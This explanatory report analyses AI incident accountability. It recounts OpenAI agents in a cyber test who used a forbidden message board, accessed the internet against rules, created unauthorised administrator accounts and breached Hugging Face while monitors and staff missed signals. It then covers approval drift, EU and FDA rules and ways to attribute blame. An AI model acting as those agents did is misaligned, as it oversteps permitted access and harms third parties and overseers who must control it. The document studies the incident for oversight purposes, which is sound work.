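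Hugging Face faced the same problem of scale, and said in its disclosure that AI agents did in hours what would usually have taken days. At first, the safety filters on commercial models blocked the investigators' material because they couldn't distinguish it from an attacker's. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own servers. Wijk and colleagues ran into similar filters, and OpenAI turned the filters off. An organisation that expects to analyse incidents with AI should arrange access to a suitable model in advance, ideally one that doesn't depend on the company under investigation.

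### What people at OpenAI knew, and when

OpenAI's own report is the main source on the people who supervised the agents. It describes several signals that staff saw before the intrusion.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team observed an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The account of that month doesn't record a response |
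| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and its message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of a software service | They took the service offline, kept its stored data and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | | Cyber tests resumed on a rebuilt service |
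| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity, which responders linked to ExploitGym | They began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | They contacted Hugging Face |

The intrusion into Hugging Face took place between the events in the fourth and fifth rows, and OpenAI learned of its own connection to it almost by accident. After reading Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Three days later it wrote again about the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in response to the intrusion, and that the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its investigation. Willison (2026) calls this his favourite detail of the story in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

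Before that exchange, Hugging Face had a list of stolen credentials but didn't know who had taken them, and OpenAI didn't know where its agents had been. The companies linked the agents to the stolen credentials by comparing their records, much as an auditor compares a harness's record with one kept by a second writer, though nobody had planned this comparison.

### Missing evidence and unused evidence

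Some of the failures came from missing or inaccessible evidence. Hugging Face couldn't identify the operator from the records it first published. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, and resets had wiped parts of them. These gaps made the reconstruction slower and less certain, but filling them probably wouldn't have prevented the attack.

In the earlier failures, by contrast, the company had the information, but it hadn't reached the people deciding how to respond. In late May, one team had seen both the message board and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June, responders connected the board to a particular test. Yet on 5 and 6 July, when OpenAI was dealing with a serious breach of its own systems, neither the board's existence nor the significance of the agents' communication was "apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response".

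The advice of 27 June doesn't fit neatly into either group. The people who gave it knew about the alert and the message board, so some of the evidence had reached people with influence over the decision. They judged that the run could continue, but they may not have had all the evidence. OpenAI's later reconstruction shows that agents had created unauthorised administrator accounts the day before, but responders reported finding such an account only on 5 July. ExploitGym also asks agents to break into software, so an alert about suspicious network activity during the test may have looked at the time like the test working as intended.

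The decision to resume on 7 July deserves at least as much attention. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI approved the restart, but they don't say who approved it or what that person knew. If the approver thought the problem was a faulty software service, rebuilding it was a reasonable response. Someone who knew that agents had been coordinating through it for weeks might have asked what would stop them from doing so again. A decision event would have recorded what the approver had read, and a rule could have required a list of open or recent incidents before any restart. An organisation can impose such a rule without collecting more data about its agents.

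Between 8 and 19 July, the agents explicitly discussed the message board and the attack in their transcripts, but no person or monitor raised the alarm. OpenAI had used software to monitor its models' reasoning, mainly when staff used them for coding, and had paid less attention to research runs. It now says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If that is right, the transcripts contained enough evidence for a timely warning, but nobody was reading them. The outside investigators didn't assess safeguards, so OpenAI's estimate still needs independent confirmation.

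OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response, and it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents. Its planned changes include defining which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who may pause a run or approve a restart. When the new monitors raise a severe alert, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the burden of proof that seems to have applied on 27 June, when the run continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it.

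### How independent the investigation was

METR and Redwood's investigation was independent in some important respects. The investigators took no payment, chose their own methods, and challenged OpenAI's first selection of transcripts until they got a better one. But OpenAI controlled the conditions of the investigation, and Wijk and colleagues explain openly how it did so.

The agreed scope is the most serious limitation. OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the signals in May and the later breach of OpenAI's own systems. The parties agreed on seven questions, on topics such as which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The scope left out OpenAI's own investigation, its safeguards, its planned repairs and any attempt to confirm the claims in its report. The result is a detailed outside account of what the agents did, but the information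 about what people at OpenAI knew and decided, which matters more for accountability, comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private version quoted over 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. This assurance is valuable, but readers have to take it on trust. The redactions also prevent readers from checking at least one estimate. The investigators first calculated that they had lost 7.5% of the agents' activity to resets, then lowered the figure to 3% or 4% for reasons that OpenAI redacted.

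METR also depends on good relations with AI companies, and Wijk and colleagues say they were aware that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They acknowledge that this concern affected some of their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, and they revised the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stand by their substantive conclusions despite these pressures, say OpenAI was forthcoming with answers and data, and call the exercise "an excellent precedent".

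The record of the three visits gives some support to both views. OpenAI widened access when the investigators showed that their data was incomplete, and a company intent on hiding something would be unlikely to help prove that its first selection covered only 30% of the activity. But OpenAI could have refused. After the first visit, the investigators proposed getting broader data, but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose that option, saying the full data would take too long to assemble. It provided most of what they wanted only after a second proposal in mid-August.

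Those two proposals suggest that future investigators should ask at the start for records selected by a simple, stated rule, and for enough information to test whether the selection is complete. They also need enough computing capacity to analyse the records. Over the three visits, OpenAI raised the limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, which the investigators describe as very helpful. This investigation did not cover three questions from a wider list that METR had set out in an earlier post: whether the incident was part of a pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how their behaviour arose in training.

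None of this would cover the decisions of 27 June and 7 July unless the scope also included the company's own staff. An investigator would need the on-call notes, the approval to restart and interviews with the people involved, and a company has reason to guard those more closely than its agents' transcripts. A public authority with legal powers could investigate without the company's invitation, and might be able to demand this evidence. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before anyone knew whose agents were responsible, and Schneier asks why the United States isn't prosecuting OpenAI under its computer crime law.

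## How a system's risk drifts from what was approved

By the time OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, its agents had used an unauthorised message board and created administrator accounts for themselves. Investigators reconstructed this afterwards. An organisation can also look for such differences before an incident by comparing each system's current state with the last approved version.

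### Risk profile, risk class and scope

A system's *risk profile* is the set of facts that determine its risk class: its model version, tools, permissions, data, users and degree of human review. An approval's *scope* is the profiles it covers, the purpose it covers them for, and how long it lasts. On 2 March, the insurer approved a medium-risk system that could pay up to €500 without human review. Suppose the approval also named the model version the insurer had tested, 3.1, and limited the system to claims for damaged property.

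*Risk-profile drift* is a difference between the profile or class in force and the one last approved that no approval covers. In machine learning, "drift" usually means a statistical change, such as *data drift*, a change in the inputs a model receives, or *performance drift*, a change in how often its answers are right. If a large garage starts printing fainter invoices, the insurer's agents may make more mistakes even though their profile is still as approved. Raising the payment limit changes the profile and does not affect the agents' accuracy, but each mistake can now cost more.

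An organisation needs samples of inputs and outputs, and often the correct answers, to detect statistical drift. Detecting risk-profile drift instead requires approvals and a history of configurations, so a tool built for one can miss the other. Ojewale and colleagues list a *DriftDetected* event among those that monitoring software emits. Such software could report that misreadings had become more common, but it would need access to the approvals to report that nobody had approved a higher limit.

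### Four forms of drift

| What changes | Example at the insurer | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The class, without approval | "Medium" becomes "low" | The register, compared with the approval |
| The system, while the class stays the same | The limit rises to €5,000 | Configuration history and run records |
| The people or purposes it serves | Staff start sending it injury claims | Run records |
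| The classification rule | Any system that pays money now counts as high risk | Dated versions of the rule |

There may be a good reason to edit a system's risk class, but the class often determines how much scrutiny the system gets. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a bank may do little more than list and monitor a model it considers immaterial, and watch for conditions that could make it material. Changing "medium" to "low" can therefore remove the reviewers who would have questioned the next change. At the insurer, the largest increase in the payment limit came thirteen days after the edit.

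EU law has a similar weak point. A provider can sometimes classify its own system as not high-risk even though it relates to a use on the AI Act's high-risk list, for example because the system only does preparatory work. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, notes that authorities can overrule this classification, and that much depends on how well the provider documented its decision.

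Schnurr sorts changes to a system into four layers: the model, the system around it (such as its tools and prompts), the safeguards, and organisational arrangements such as human oversight. Some changes that matter look minor. In one example, a company's human resources department uses a vendor's settings page to adjust how an AI system scores job applicants and to lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The code and training data stay the same, but the risk profile may shift.

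A system can also drift because another system changes. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery, and another system on the ward uses that rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm. The rating system's vendor recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance. The ward system stays the same, but it now receives ratings unlike those its vendor validated it on, and it may perform worse. A profile should therefore list the versions of any other systems that supply inputs.

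The insurer avoids part of this problem by counting its three agents as one system. The European Commission's draft classification guidelines take a similar approach. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), they treat several systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual.

A system can be put to new uses without any technical change. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company licenses a general-purpose assistant for all its staff. People in HR use it to summarise CVs, and some go on to compare candidates systematically. At some point the company may be using the assistant for recruitment, which the Act treats as high-risk, but it is unclear when. This matters because an organisation that uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose can take on the much heavier duties of a provider, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case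 a high-risk AI system?* (2026).

An agent with access to a company's systems might rank candidates as one step in a broader task, without anyone having chosen to use it for that. The configuration would look the same as before, so the organisation has to check the run records to see who used the system and for what.

Finally, the classification rule can change while the system and its use stay the same. The EU's Digital Omnibus, published on EUR-Lex, amends the definition of a "safety component" because the old wording risked classing too many systems as high-risk. Some unchanged systems may therefore leave the high-risk class. The Omnibus also tightens some rules. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists a ninth banned practice, which covers AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate content or child sexual abuse material. The ban takes effect in December 2026 and could apply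 to an existing "nudification" app whose code has not changed.

An organisation should keep dated versions of its own rule for the same reason. Without them, a reviewer who finds a system rated "medium" that would be rated "high" under the current rule can't tell whether the system or the rule changed.

### A rule for detecting drift

For each date, an auditor or a program can take these steps:

1. Find the last approval in force, with any amendments or waivers.
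2. Compare its class and profile with those on record for that date.
3. Compare its purpose and users with what the run records show.
4. Flag any material difference that no later approval covers.

In symbols, let $x_f(t)$ be the recorded value of field $f$ on date $t$, and let $B_f(t)$ be the set of values that the approvals in force on that date permit. The fields that are out of scope are

$$D(t) = \{\, f : x_f(t) \notin B_f(t) \,\}$$

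The insurer's payment limit can be anything up to €500, so cutting it to €300 raises no flag. The model version must be 3.1. If the record or the approval lacks a value, the result should be "undecidable", just as it is for a payment rule that depends on a missing field. To catch a change in the classification rule, the program also applies today's rule to the approved profile and raises a flag if the resulting class differs from the approved one.

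Running this comparison only when somebody changes a configuration can miss drift, because use can spread, rules can change and approvals can expire while the configuration stays the same. Suppose a manager had signed a waiver allowing a €1,000 limit until 31 May, to clear a backlog after a storm. On 1 June the limit would be out of scope although nobody had changed it. A daily comparison would find this.

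A later approval resolves a flag only from the approval date onward. If the insurer approved the €5,000 limit on 20 June, the limit would be in scope from that day, but the trail should still show that the 17 June payment was out of scope.

The comparison also depends on an accurate current profile. Run records show which tools an agent has called, but an agent can hold a permission for months without using it, so these records alone understate what it could do. Configuration records show which tools an agent may call, but they can miss access that agents obtain for themselves. OpenAI's agents, for example, held unauthorised administrator accounts for more than a week before responders reported finding one. Regularly checking the service's accounts against a list of approved ones might have revealed them sooner.

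### The insurer's four changes

The insurer can apply the rule to its own history, taking the approval of 2 March as the baseline throughout:

| Date | On record | Approved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 April | Limit of €1,000 | Up to €500 | Flag |
| 9 May | Version 3.2 answers | Version 3.1 | Flag, if the record shows which version answered |
| 20 May | Class "low" | Class "medium" | Flag |
| 2 June | Limit of €5,000 | Up to €500 | The limit flag stays open and grows from 2 to 10 times the approved value |

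By 17 June, three fields were out of scope: the limit for 64 days, the model version for 39 and the class for 28. The first flag would have appeared nine weeks before the €4,800 payment, but it could have prevented the payment only if somebody had responded to it.

The flag for 20 May depends on where the insurer stored the approved class. If the only copy was in the register, the edit overwrote it, so the program compares "low" with "low" and finds no difference. If the approval event has its own copy, the program finds the difference even though the register kept no history. The program still can't identify who made the edit, and it can narrow the date only to the interval between two comparisons.

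The change of 9 May is even easier to miss. These are the relevant fields from two run records, one from either side of it:

| Field | 8 May | 10 May |
|---|---|---|
| Model requested | claims-model | claims-model |
| Model that answered | claims-model 3.1 | claims-model 3.2 |

If a harness records only the first field, the two entries are identical, and comparing them cannot reveal the new version. The approval also has to name a version. If it covers only "claims-model", it also covers 3.2, and the insurer has in effect approved any model the provider serves under that name.

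A provider might also change a model's behaviour without changing the version label. To detect this, the insurer could run the same stored invoices through the system every week. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's research service, discuss measuring a change in behaviour directly, either by comparing the two versions' capability profiles or by comparing their answers to individual questions. Comparing answers can reveal differences that the profiles hide, because two versions may each misread two invoices out of 200 without misreading the same two. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't say how much change makes a model a new one, because they regard that as a question of law and policy.

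### When small steps add up

Under the approval of 2 March, any limit above €500 is out of scope. Many organisations would rather tolerate modest increases. Suppose the insurer required a new approval only when a limit rose more than fivefold:

| Change | Against the previous limit | Against the approved limit |
|---|---|---|
| 14 April, €500 to €1,000 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 2 June, €1,000 to €5,000 | 5 times | 10 times |

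A rule that compares each new limit with the previous one misses both increases, because neither is more than fivefold. A rule that uses the approved limit as its baseline catches the second, which is a tenfold increase and needs approval. Under the first rule, another fivefold increase would take the limit to €25,000, or 50 times what the insurer approved, without being flagged. In general, a rule that tolerates a factor of $r$ at each step permits a total increase of $r^n$ after $n$ steps.

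The approved value should therefore remain the baseline until somebody approves a new one, and every change request should show it. A request for the 2 June change that showed only "€1,000 to €5,000" would have looked like a fivefold increase, although the new limit was ten times the approved €500.

Schnurr suggests a related safeguard for EU law, which is to reassess periodically whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial one. He acknowledges that this would create more compliance work. For a single number such as a payment limit, comparing every change with the approved value serves the same purpose with almost no extra work. Periodic reassessment is more useful when changes affect different parts of a profile and have no common scale.

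The insurer's changes of 9 May and 2 June together caused many inflated claims to be paid automatically, which neither change would have done alone. Misreadings became much more common after the new model version arrived, but most of the inflated claims still went to a person while the limit was €1,000. If the limit had gone up with the old version in place, there would have been few inflated claims to pay. A reviewer who considered either change alone might reasonably have accepted it. Whoever handles a flag should therefore reassess the class using the whole profile, including fields that raised no flag.

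### What EU law counts as a substantial modification

Regulators also have to decide which changes matter. The EU AI Act's central term for this is *substantial modification*, defined in Article 3(23), which Pacchiardi and colleagues quote in full. It means a change made after a system is on the market or in service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial *conformity assessment*, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect compliance with those requirements or modify the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

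Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the same organisation keeps using it. Systems that keep learning after release are exempt for changes that the provider determined at the initial assessment and described in the technical documentation. Schnurr adds that, under the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, nobody has to repeat tests on aspects of a product that a modification doesn't affect.

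The text is less clear about changes whose effects nobody has tested yet. Article 3(23) covers a change that affects compliance. Recital 128, in the Act's explanatory introduction, covers one that "may affect" it, and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. A new model version could count as soon as it arrives under the recital's wording, but a provider could argue from the article's wording that it doesn't count until tests show a problem.

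Schnurr considers a case in which a vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside a recruitment system with a newer version and the accuracy changes significantly. He concludes that whether the system needs reassessment depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated such an update, or whether the exemption for learning systems applies. This gives providers a reason to define the initial assessment broadly, so that fewer later changes require reassessment.

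When Schnurr wrote in June 2026, the European Commission had not yet issued its guidance on substantial modification. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk, and they aren't binding.

If the high-risk rules covered the insurer's claims agents, the higher payment limits could count as substantial modifications, because a person would review fewer payments and the Act requires human oversight. The edit of 20 May wouldn't count, because it changed only the insurer's register. Moving from property claims to injury claims would raise the question of whether the system's purpose had changed. Schnurr finds that question fairly easy to answer when a system moves from one listed high-risk use to another, but ambiguous when it expands within a single listed use.

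The same change can also affect a system's legal risk class and the insurer's own risk class differently. Mondaq reports that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. If the insurer removed its human reviewers, its own class for the system should go up, while the legal class would stay the same.

A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes the provider of the modified system. But Schnurr finds no direct duty in the Act to tell the original provider about the modification, and a company that sells access to a general-purpose system may be unable to see how every customer uses it. The organisation using a system will therefore often be the only one with the records needed to detect drift.

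### Rules for medical devices and bank models

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows makers of AI-enabled medical devices to get some changes approved in advance, through a *predetermined change control plan*. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, the maker uses the plan to describe the modifications it intends to make, explain how it will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can carry out those modifications without applying again.

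Changes outside the plan follow the usual rules. For many devices, these require a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in the intended use. The two tests are similar to those in the EU AI Act, but the FDA plan gives more detail on how to prove that a planned change went well.

US bank regulators leave more to the banks they supervise. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced guidance from 2011. The new text defines a model's *materiality* by its purpose and exposure, which is how much the bank's business decisions depend on the model's output. A bank that extends a model beyond its original use should consider further analysis of the new use and review its existing controls. The timing of validation depends partly on how often and how much the model changes. The 2011 guidance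 called for a review of each model at least once a year, but the new text sets no interval.

The idea of exposure would help the insurer. Its accuracy data don't show why the change of 2 June was dangerous, but the amount of money the system can pay without a person's involvement does. The guidance has little force as a rule for agents, though. Banks don't have to follow it, and a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing quickly, leaving banks to choose controls for such systems under their own risk management. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* adds that the new guidance is for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas the old guidance applied to banks of any size.

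### Reassessment triggers for frontier models

Developers of the most capable models have tied reassessment mainly to gains in ability. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since revised, called for a comprehensive assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed this way. A model met this condition if its *effective compute*, which combines computing power with improvements in training methods, had grown at least fourfold, as judged by performance on risk-related tests. It also met the condition once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated.

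Both conditions handle a series of small changes well, because they measure from the last full assessment. But raising an agent's payment limit wouldn't trigger either one, because it makes the agent more dangerous without making it more capable. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 was somewhat broader. It also covered significant changes in how OpenAI deployed an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if those changes meant that earlier safety reports no longer reasonably applied.

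The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models comes closer to the idea of a risk profile. Companies that sign its safety chapter must report on each model that poses systemic risk. They must update the report when they have reason to believe their case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. The code's examples include giving a model more tools and materially changing how it is used. Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model hasn't changed.

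| Rules | Baseline | What calls for a new assessment |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The initial conformity assessment | An unforeseen change that affects compliance or modifies the purpose |
| FDA, devices with a change plan | The authorised device and its plan | A change outside the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change in intended use |
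| US bank guidance | The model's original use, its exposure and its expected performance | The bank decides, considering new uses and the scope of changes |
| Anthropic's 2024 policy | The last model that had a full assessment | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements |
| EU code of practice | The latest report on the model | Reason to believe that the case for accepting the risks no longer holds |

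The insurer couldn't copy a threshold for its payment limit from any of these. The only numbers are Anthropic's, and they measure model capability. The broader tests require judgement and work only if somebody notices the change and asks whether it matters. A detection rule can flag the change, while the organisation decides for itself how much extra money, access or autonomy is material.

### How often drift happens

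It is hard to say how often deployed agents gain tools or permissions after approval. Schnurr's cases are stylised examples, and the bank and hospital incidents in Ojewale and colleagues' paper are scenarios, so neither source gives a rate.

An organisation with a good audit trail could measure its own rate of drift as the share of time each system spends outside its approved scope. The insurer's system was out of scope for 64 of the 107 days between the approval and the payment, or about 60%. The organisation could also count how many systems gained a tool or permission within, say, six months of approval, and how many of those additions had their own approval.

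A company that doesn't record permissions will find no growth in them, so these figures may make it look better than a company that records them. Each rate should therefore appear next to the share of days for which the answer was "undecidable".

### Too many flags

The usual objection to re-approving every change is that agents change all the time. Suppose a company runs 40 systems and each changes five times a month. If each change takes half an hour to review, the reviews take 100 hours a month. A reviewer who has just approved 190 harmless prompt edits may not look closely at the next request, even if it raises a payment limit. Re-approval then becomes a formality, which may be worse than no approval because its tidy records give later readers false confidence.

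Schnurr is more concerned about developers, arguing that a very broad definition of substantial modification would discourage companies from improving their systems and that routine changes should generally stay outside it. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which stand to gain from fewer reassessments, were among the companies that provided support or input for the series that includes his paper, though CERRE states that the views are his own. His point about incentives is reasonable whoever benefits, because a company that must repeat an expensive assessment after fixing a fault has a reason to leave the fault alone.

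Much of this problem disappears if the organisation approves permitted ranges in advance, as the FDA does with its plans. On 2 March, the insurer could have approved the following:

- The payment limit may rise to €1,000.
- A new model version may go live if it makes at most one tenfold misreading on 200 stored invoices.
- Any other change to the limit, model, tools, purpose or class needs a new approval.

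The increase of 14 April would then have been in scope and raised no flag. The edit of 20 May and the increase of 2 June would each have needed an approval. The new model version would almost certainly have failed its test. If its true error rate was 17 in 400, as in the insurer's samples, it had about a 1 in 600 chance of passing. The test would also have rejected some good versions. One that misread only 1 invoice in 400, like the old version, would have failed about 9% of the time, and a person would have had to look more closely.

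This works only if the insurer requests a fixed version from the provider instead of an alias. Otherwise, the new version is already processing claims by the time anyone tests it.

Pacchiardi and colleagues write that, to approve modifications in advance, a provider would ideally calculate how much a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour. They know of no technique that can do this and doubt that one will appear soon. The insurer's plan doesn't need this prediction, because it fixes the test in advance and measures each new version when it arrives. But it protects only against what the test measures, so a version that reads invoices perfectly would pass even if it had become easier to fool with instructions hidden in a claim.

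Ranges can also be so wide that few changes count as drift. If the insurer had approved "any model version and any limit up to €10,000", neither model updates nor the €5,000 limit would have counted as drift. Its reports would have looked good, even though it would still have paid €4,800 on a €480 invoice. Each range therefore needs a reason, an end date and the name of the person who approved it. It may also need a condition that links it to other fields, such as allowing the €1,000 limit only while misreadings stay below a certain rate.

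## How each agent's contribution to an outcome is traced

The insurer would have paid the right amount on 17 June, even with the unapproved €5,000 limit in force, if the intake agent had read the invoice correctly. It would probably also have done so if the assessment agent had opened the invoice. When several agents and people contribute to an outcome, "who did it?" can mean at least three things, and each may have a different answer.

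### Executor, initiator and cause

The *executor* is the agent that performed the act. The *initiator* is the person or agent that set it in motion. A *cause* is a party whose conduct made a difference to the outcome.

| Question | Answer at the insurer | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent executed the transfer? | The payment agent | A separate identity for each agent, attached to every action |
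| Who set it in motion? | The staff who put the system to work on claims, through the intake and assessment agents | Links between parent and child runs, leading back to a person |
| Whose conduct made a difference? | The intake agent, the assessment agent and whoever raised the limit | The content of each handover, the history of system changes, and evidence of what would otherwise have happened |

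The payment agent made the transfer but did nothing wrong, and the person who raised the limit took no part in the run. Investigators who looked only at the agent that made the transfer would therefore be examining the only agent that behaved as intended.

Nian and colleagues give an example in which agent A delegates a task to agent B, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service that returns sensitive data. If the log records only B's call, an auditor can see that B made it but can't tell that A started the task or that the software chose the add-on during the run.

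The executor is not always an agent. Wijk and colleagues traced 100 messages from the Hugging Face intrusion to their writers and found that one came from a background script. An agent had contributed by starting the script, which posted the message about three and a half hours after that agent's transcript ended. Searching the transcript for the moment of posting would therefore have found nothing.

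### One identity per agent

Suppose all three of the insurer's agents log in to the bank through one account, "claims-service". The bank's record then shows that claims-service sent €4,800, which any of the three could have done. The harness's record may still show that the payment agent sent it, but the bank can no longer confirm this. With shared credentials, the insurer loses its best outside evidence of which agent executed the transfer. The bank also can't refuse a transfer that the intake agent attempts, because it can't tell the agents apart.

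Each agent should have its own account, and each action should also carry a run identifier, because one agent may handle fifty claims at once.

The harness should issue these identities, since names that agents choose for themselves are weaker evidence. Agents chose their own names on the message board used in the July intrusion, and Wijk and colleagues were at first unsure whether each name belonged to a single agent. They concluded from the fuller set of transcripts that it usually did, but the board did not prevent agents from posting under each other's names. On 13 July, an agent reported that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an unwanted response.

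Some agents then began to sign their messages. By the end of that day, at least 19 had posted public keys, and the board held 429 signed messages. A valid signature showed that a message came from the holder of a particular key, but not which run held that key, because no trusted party had linked keys to runs. At least one agent also seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

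Asking the agent afterwards doesn't solve the problem either. Two of the 100 traced messages came from an agent whose computing environment had reset, wiping its memory of recent activity. In its later reasoning, the agent mentioned finding messages it did not remember sending.

### What a handover should record

A *delegation chain* is the sequence from the person or agent that set a task to the one that carried it out. Nian and colleagues propose two measures of how well a record preserves these chains. *Attribution completeness* is the share of actions whose whole chain an auditor can recover. If the insurer made 200 payments and an auditor can recover the whole chain for 180 of them, its completeness is 90%. *Attribution chain depth* is the average length of the recovered chains. Depth is harder to interpret because it also rises when a system delegates more.

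Links alone show that work passed from one agent to another. To find out where an error arose, an investigator also needs to know what was in the handover. Shah and Kathrotia would record the task, the source and trust level of the inputs, the permissions passed on, and the result that came back. Ordinary software can then check that the receiving agent didn't get more permissions than the sender had. For the claim of 17 June, the handover from the intake agent to the assessment agent might look like this:

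```
parent_run:   intake-0617-031
child_run:    assess-0617-031
task:         check the claim, then accept or refuse it
input:        amount = 4800, taken from page image img-77
permissions:  read documents; accept or refuse
duty:         open the invoice before accepting
result:       accepted, amount = 4800
```

This entry shows that the amount was already wrong when the assessment agent received it. Without the input line, a reviewer could not tell which of the two runs introduced the error.

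The "duty" line is there because an omission leaves no event of its own. An investigator can find the missing check only by comparing what the agent had to do with what it did, so Shah and Kathrotia include active obligations in their records. They also cite a test on coding tasks in which agents omitted required actions more often than they took forbidden ones. Off-the-shelf models caught at most 49% of the problems in those records.

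The overpayment also can't be traced along a single chain. The intake agent passed the amount to the payment agent, but the limit came from a configuration change two weeks earlier. Nian and colleagues note that when joint behaviour produces an outcome, an auditor has to recover part of the network of interactions, not just one chain.

### The but-for test

The *but-for test*, familiar from law, asks whether the outcome would have happened but for a particular act or omission. If the answer is no, the act or omission was necessary for the outcome. The investigator puts one thing right, leaves everything else as it was, and works out the result:

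| What is put right | What happens next | Overpayment? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The system pays €4,800 | Yes |
| The intake agent reads €480 | The system pays €480 | No |
| The assessment agent opens the invoice | It notices that the amounts differ | No |
| The limit stays at €1,000 | A person reviews the claim and catches the error | No |

Each of the three faults was necessary, so each passes the test, but the last two rows depend on assumptions. In its own report, the insurer rated it "unknown" whether the assessment agent would have caught the error, and a busy clerk might have approved €4,800 without looking at the invoice. In that case, the raised limit made no difference to this payment, although it was still outside what had been approved.

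The answer also depends on what the agent's conduct is compared with. Removing the payment agent would have prevented the overpayment, but also every other payment. The useful comparison for the insurer is between what an agent did and what it should have done. The payment agent did what it should have done, so nothing in its conduct needs correcting.

The test can also count too many decisions as contributions. The claimant's decision to file a claim and the garage's decision to print a faint decimal point were also necessary. The insurer cannot calculate which of these to investigate, so it has to choose the candidates first, usually by looking for departures from a rule, a duty or an approval.

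### Dividing an outcome with the Shapley value

The but-for test gives a yes or no for each candidate. To compare contributions, people sometimes assign each candidate a share of the outcome. The best-known way to calculate these shares is the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the participants.

Let $N$ be the set of $n$ candidate faults, and let $v(S)$ be the overpayment if only the faults in $S$ occur and the rest are put right. The share of fault $i$ is

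$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

In words, the faults are added one at a time in every possible order, and each is assigned the average change in $v$ it makes when added. At the insurer, $v$ is €4,320 when all three faults are present and zero otherwise, so the last fault added makes the whole difference. Each fault is last in two of the six possible orders, so each is assigned one third, or €1,440.

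If the clerk would have caught only three in four such errors, the expected overpayment with the old limit would be a quarter of €4,320 instead of zero. The raised limit's share then falls to 25%, and the misreading and the missed check each rise to 37.5%. The shares change even though the records of 17 June are identical in both cases, because they depend on an estimate of how often the clerk, who never saw the claim, would have caught the error.

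### When either of two agents would have been enough

Suppose the insurer adds a second assessment agent and pays a claim if either agent accepts it. Both accept the €4,800 without opening the invoice. If only one agent had checked the invoice, the other would still have let the payment through. The but-for test therefore clears both agents when applied to one at a time, even though the overpayment would not have happened if both had checked.

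The Shapley value handles this case better. Whichever agent's failure enters first makes the whole difference, and the other adds nothing. Each agent's failure is first in one of the two orders, so each gets one half. (This takes the misreading and the limit as given and divides the outcome only between the two missed checks.)

Now suppose the insurer pays only if both agents accept. Either agent could then have stopped the payment alone, so the but-for test identifies both. The Shapley value again gives each agent one half, but repairing one agent would have prevented the overpayment under this rule and not under the "either" rule. An investigator who reports shares should therefore report the but-for results next to them, including results for groups of agents.

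### Why the shares are not shares of blame

Shapley shares depend on how the investigator divides up the events. Suppose one employee requested the higher limit and another entered it in the system. If each step was necessary, there are now four faults, and each gets a quarter share. The two employees together account for half of the overpayment, and the intake agent's share has dropped from a third to a quarter, although nobody did anything different.

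The shares also don't reflect what anyone knew, was supposed to do or had the authority to do, all of which matter in deciding who must answer for the payment. The intake agent misread a faint decimal point. Somebody at the insurer raised the payment limit to €5,000, although the approval of 2 March allowed only €500. Each of them gets a third because the calculation depends only on whether the outcome changes.

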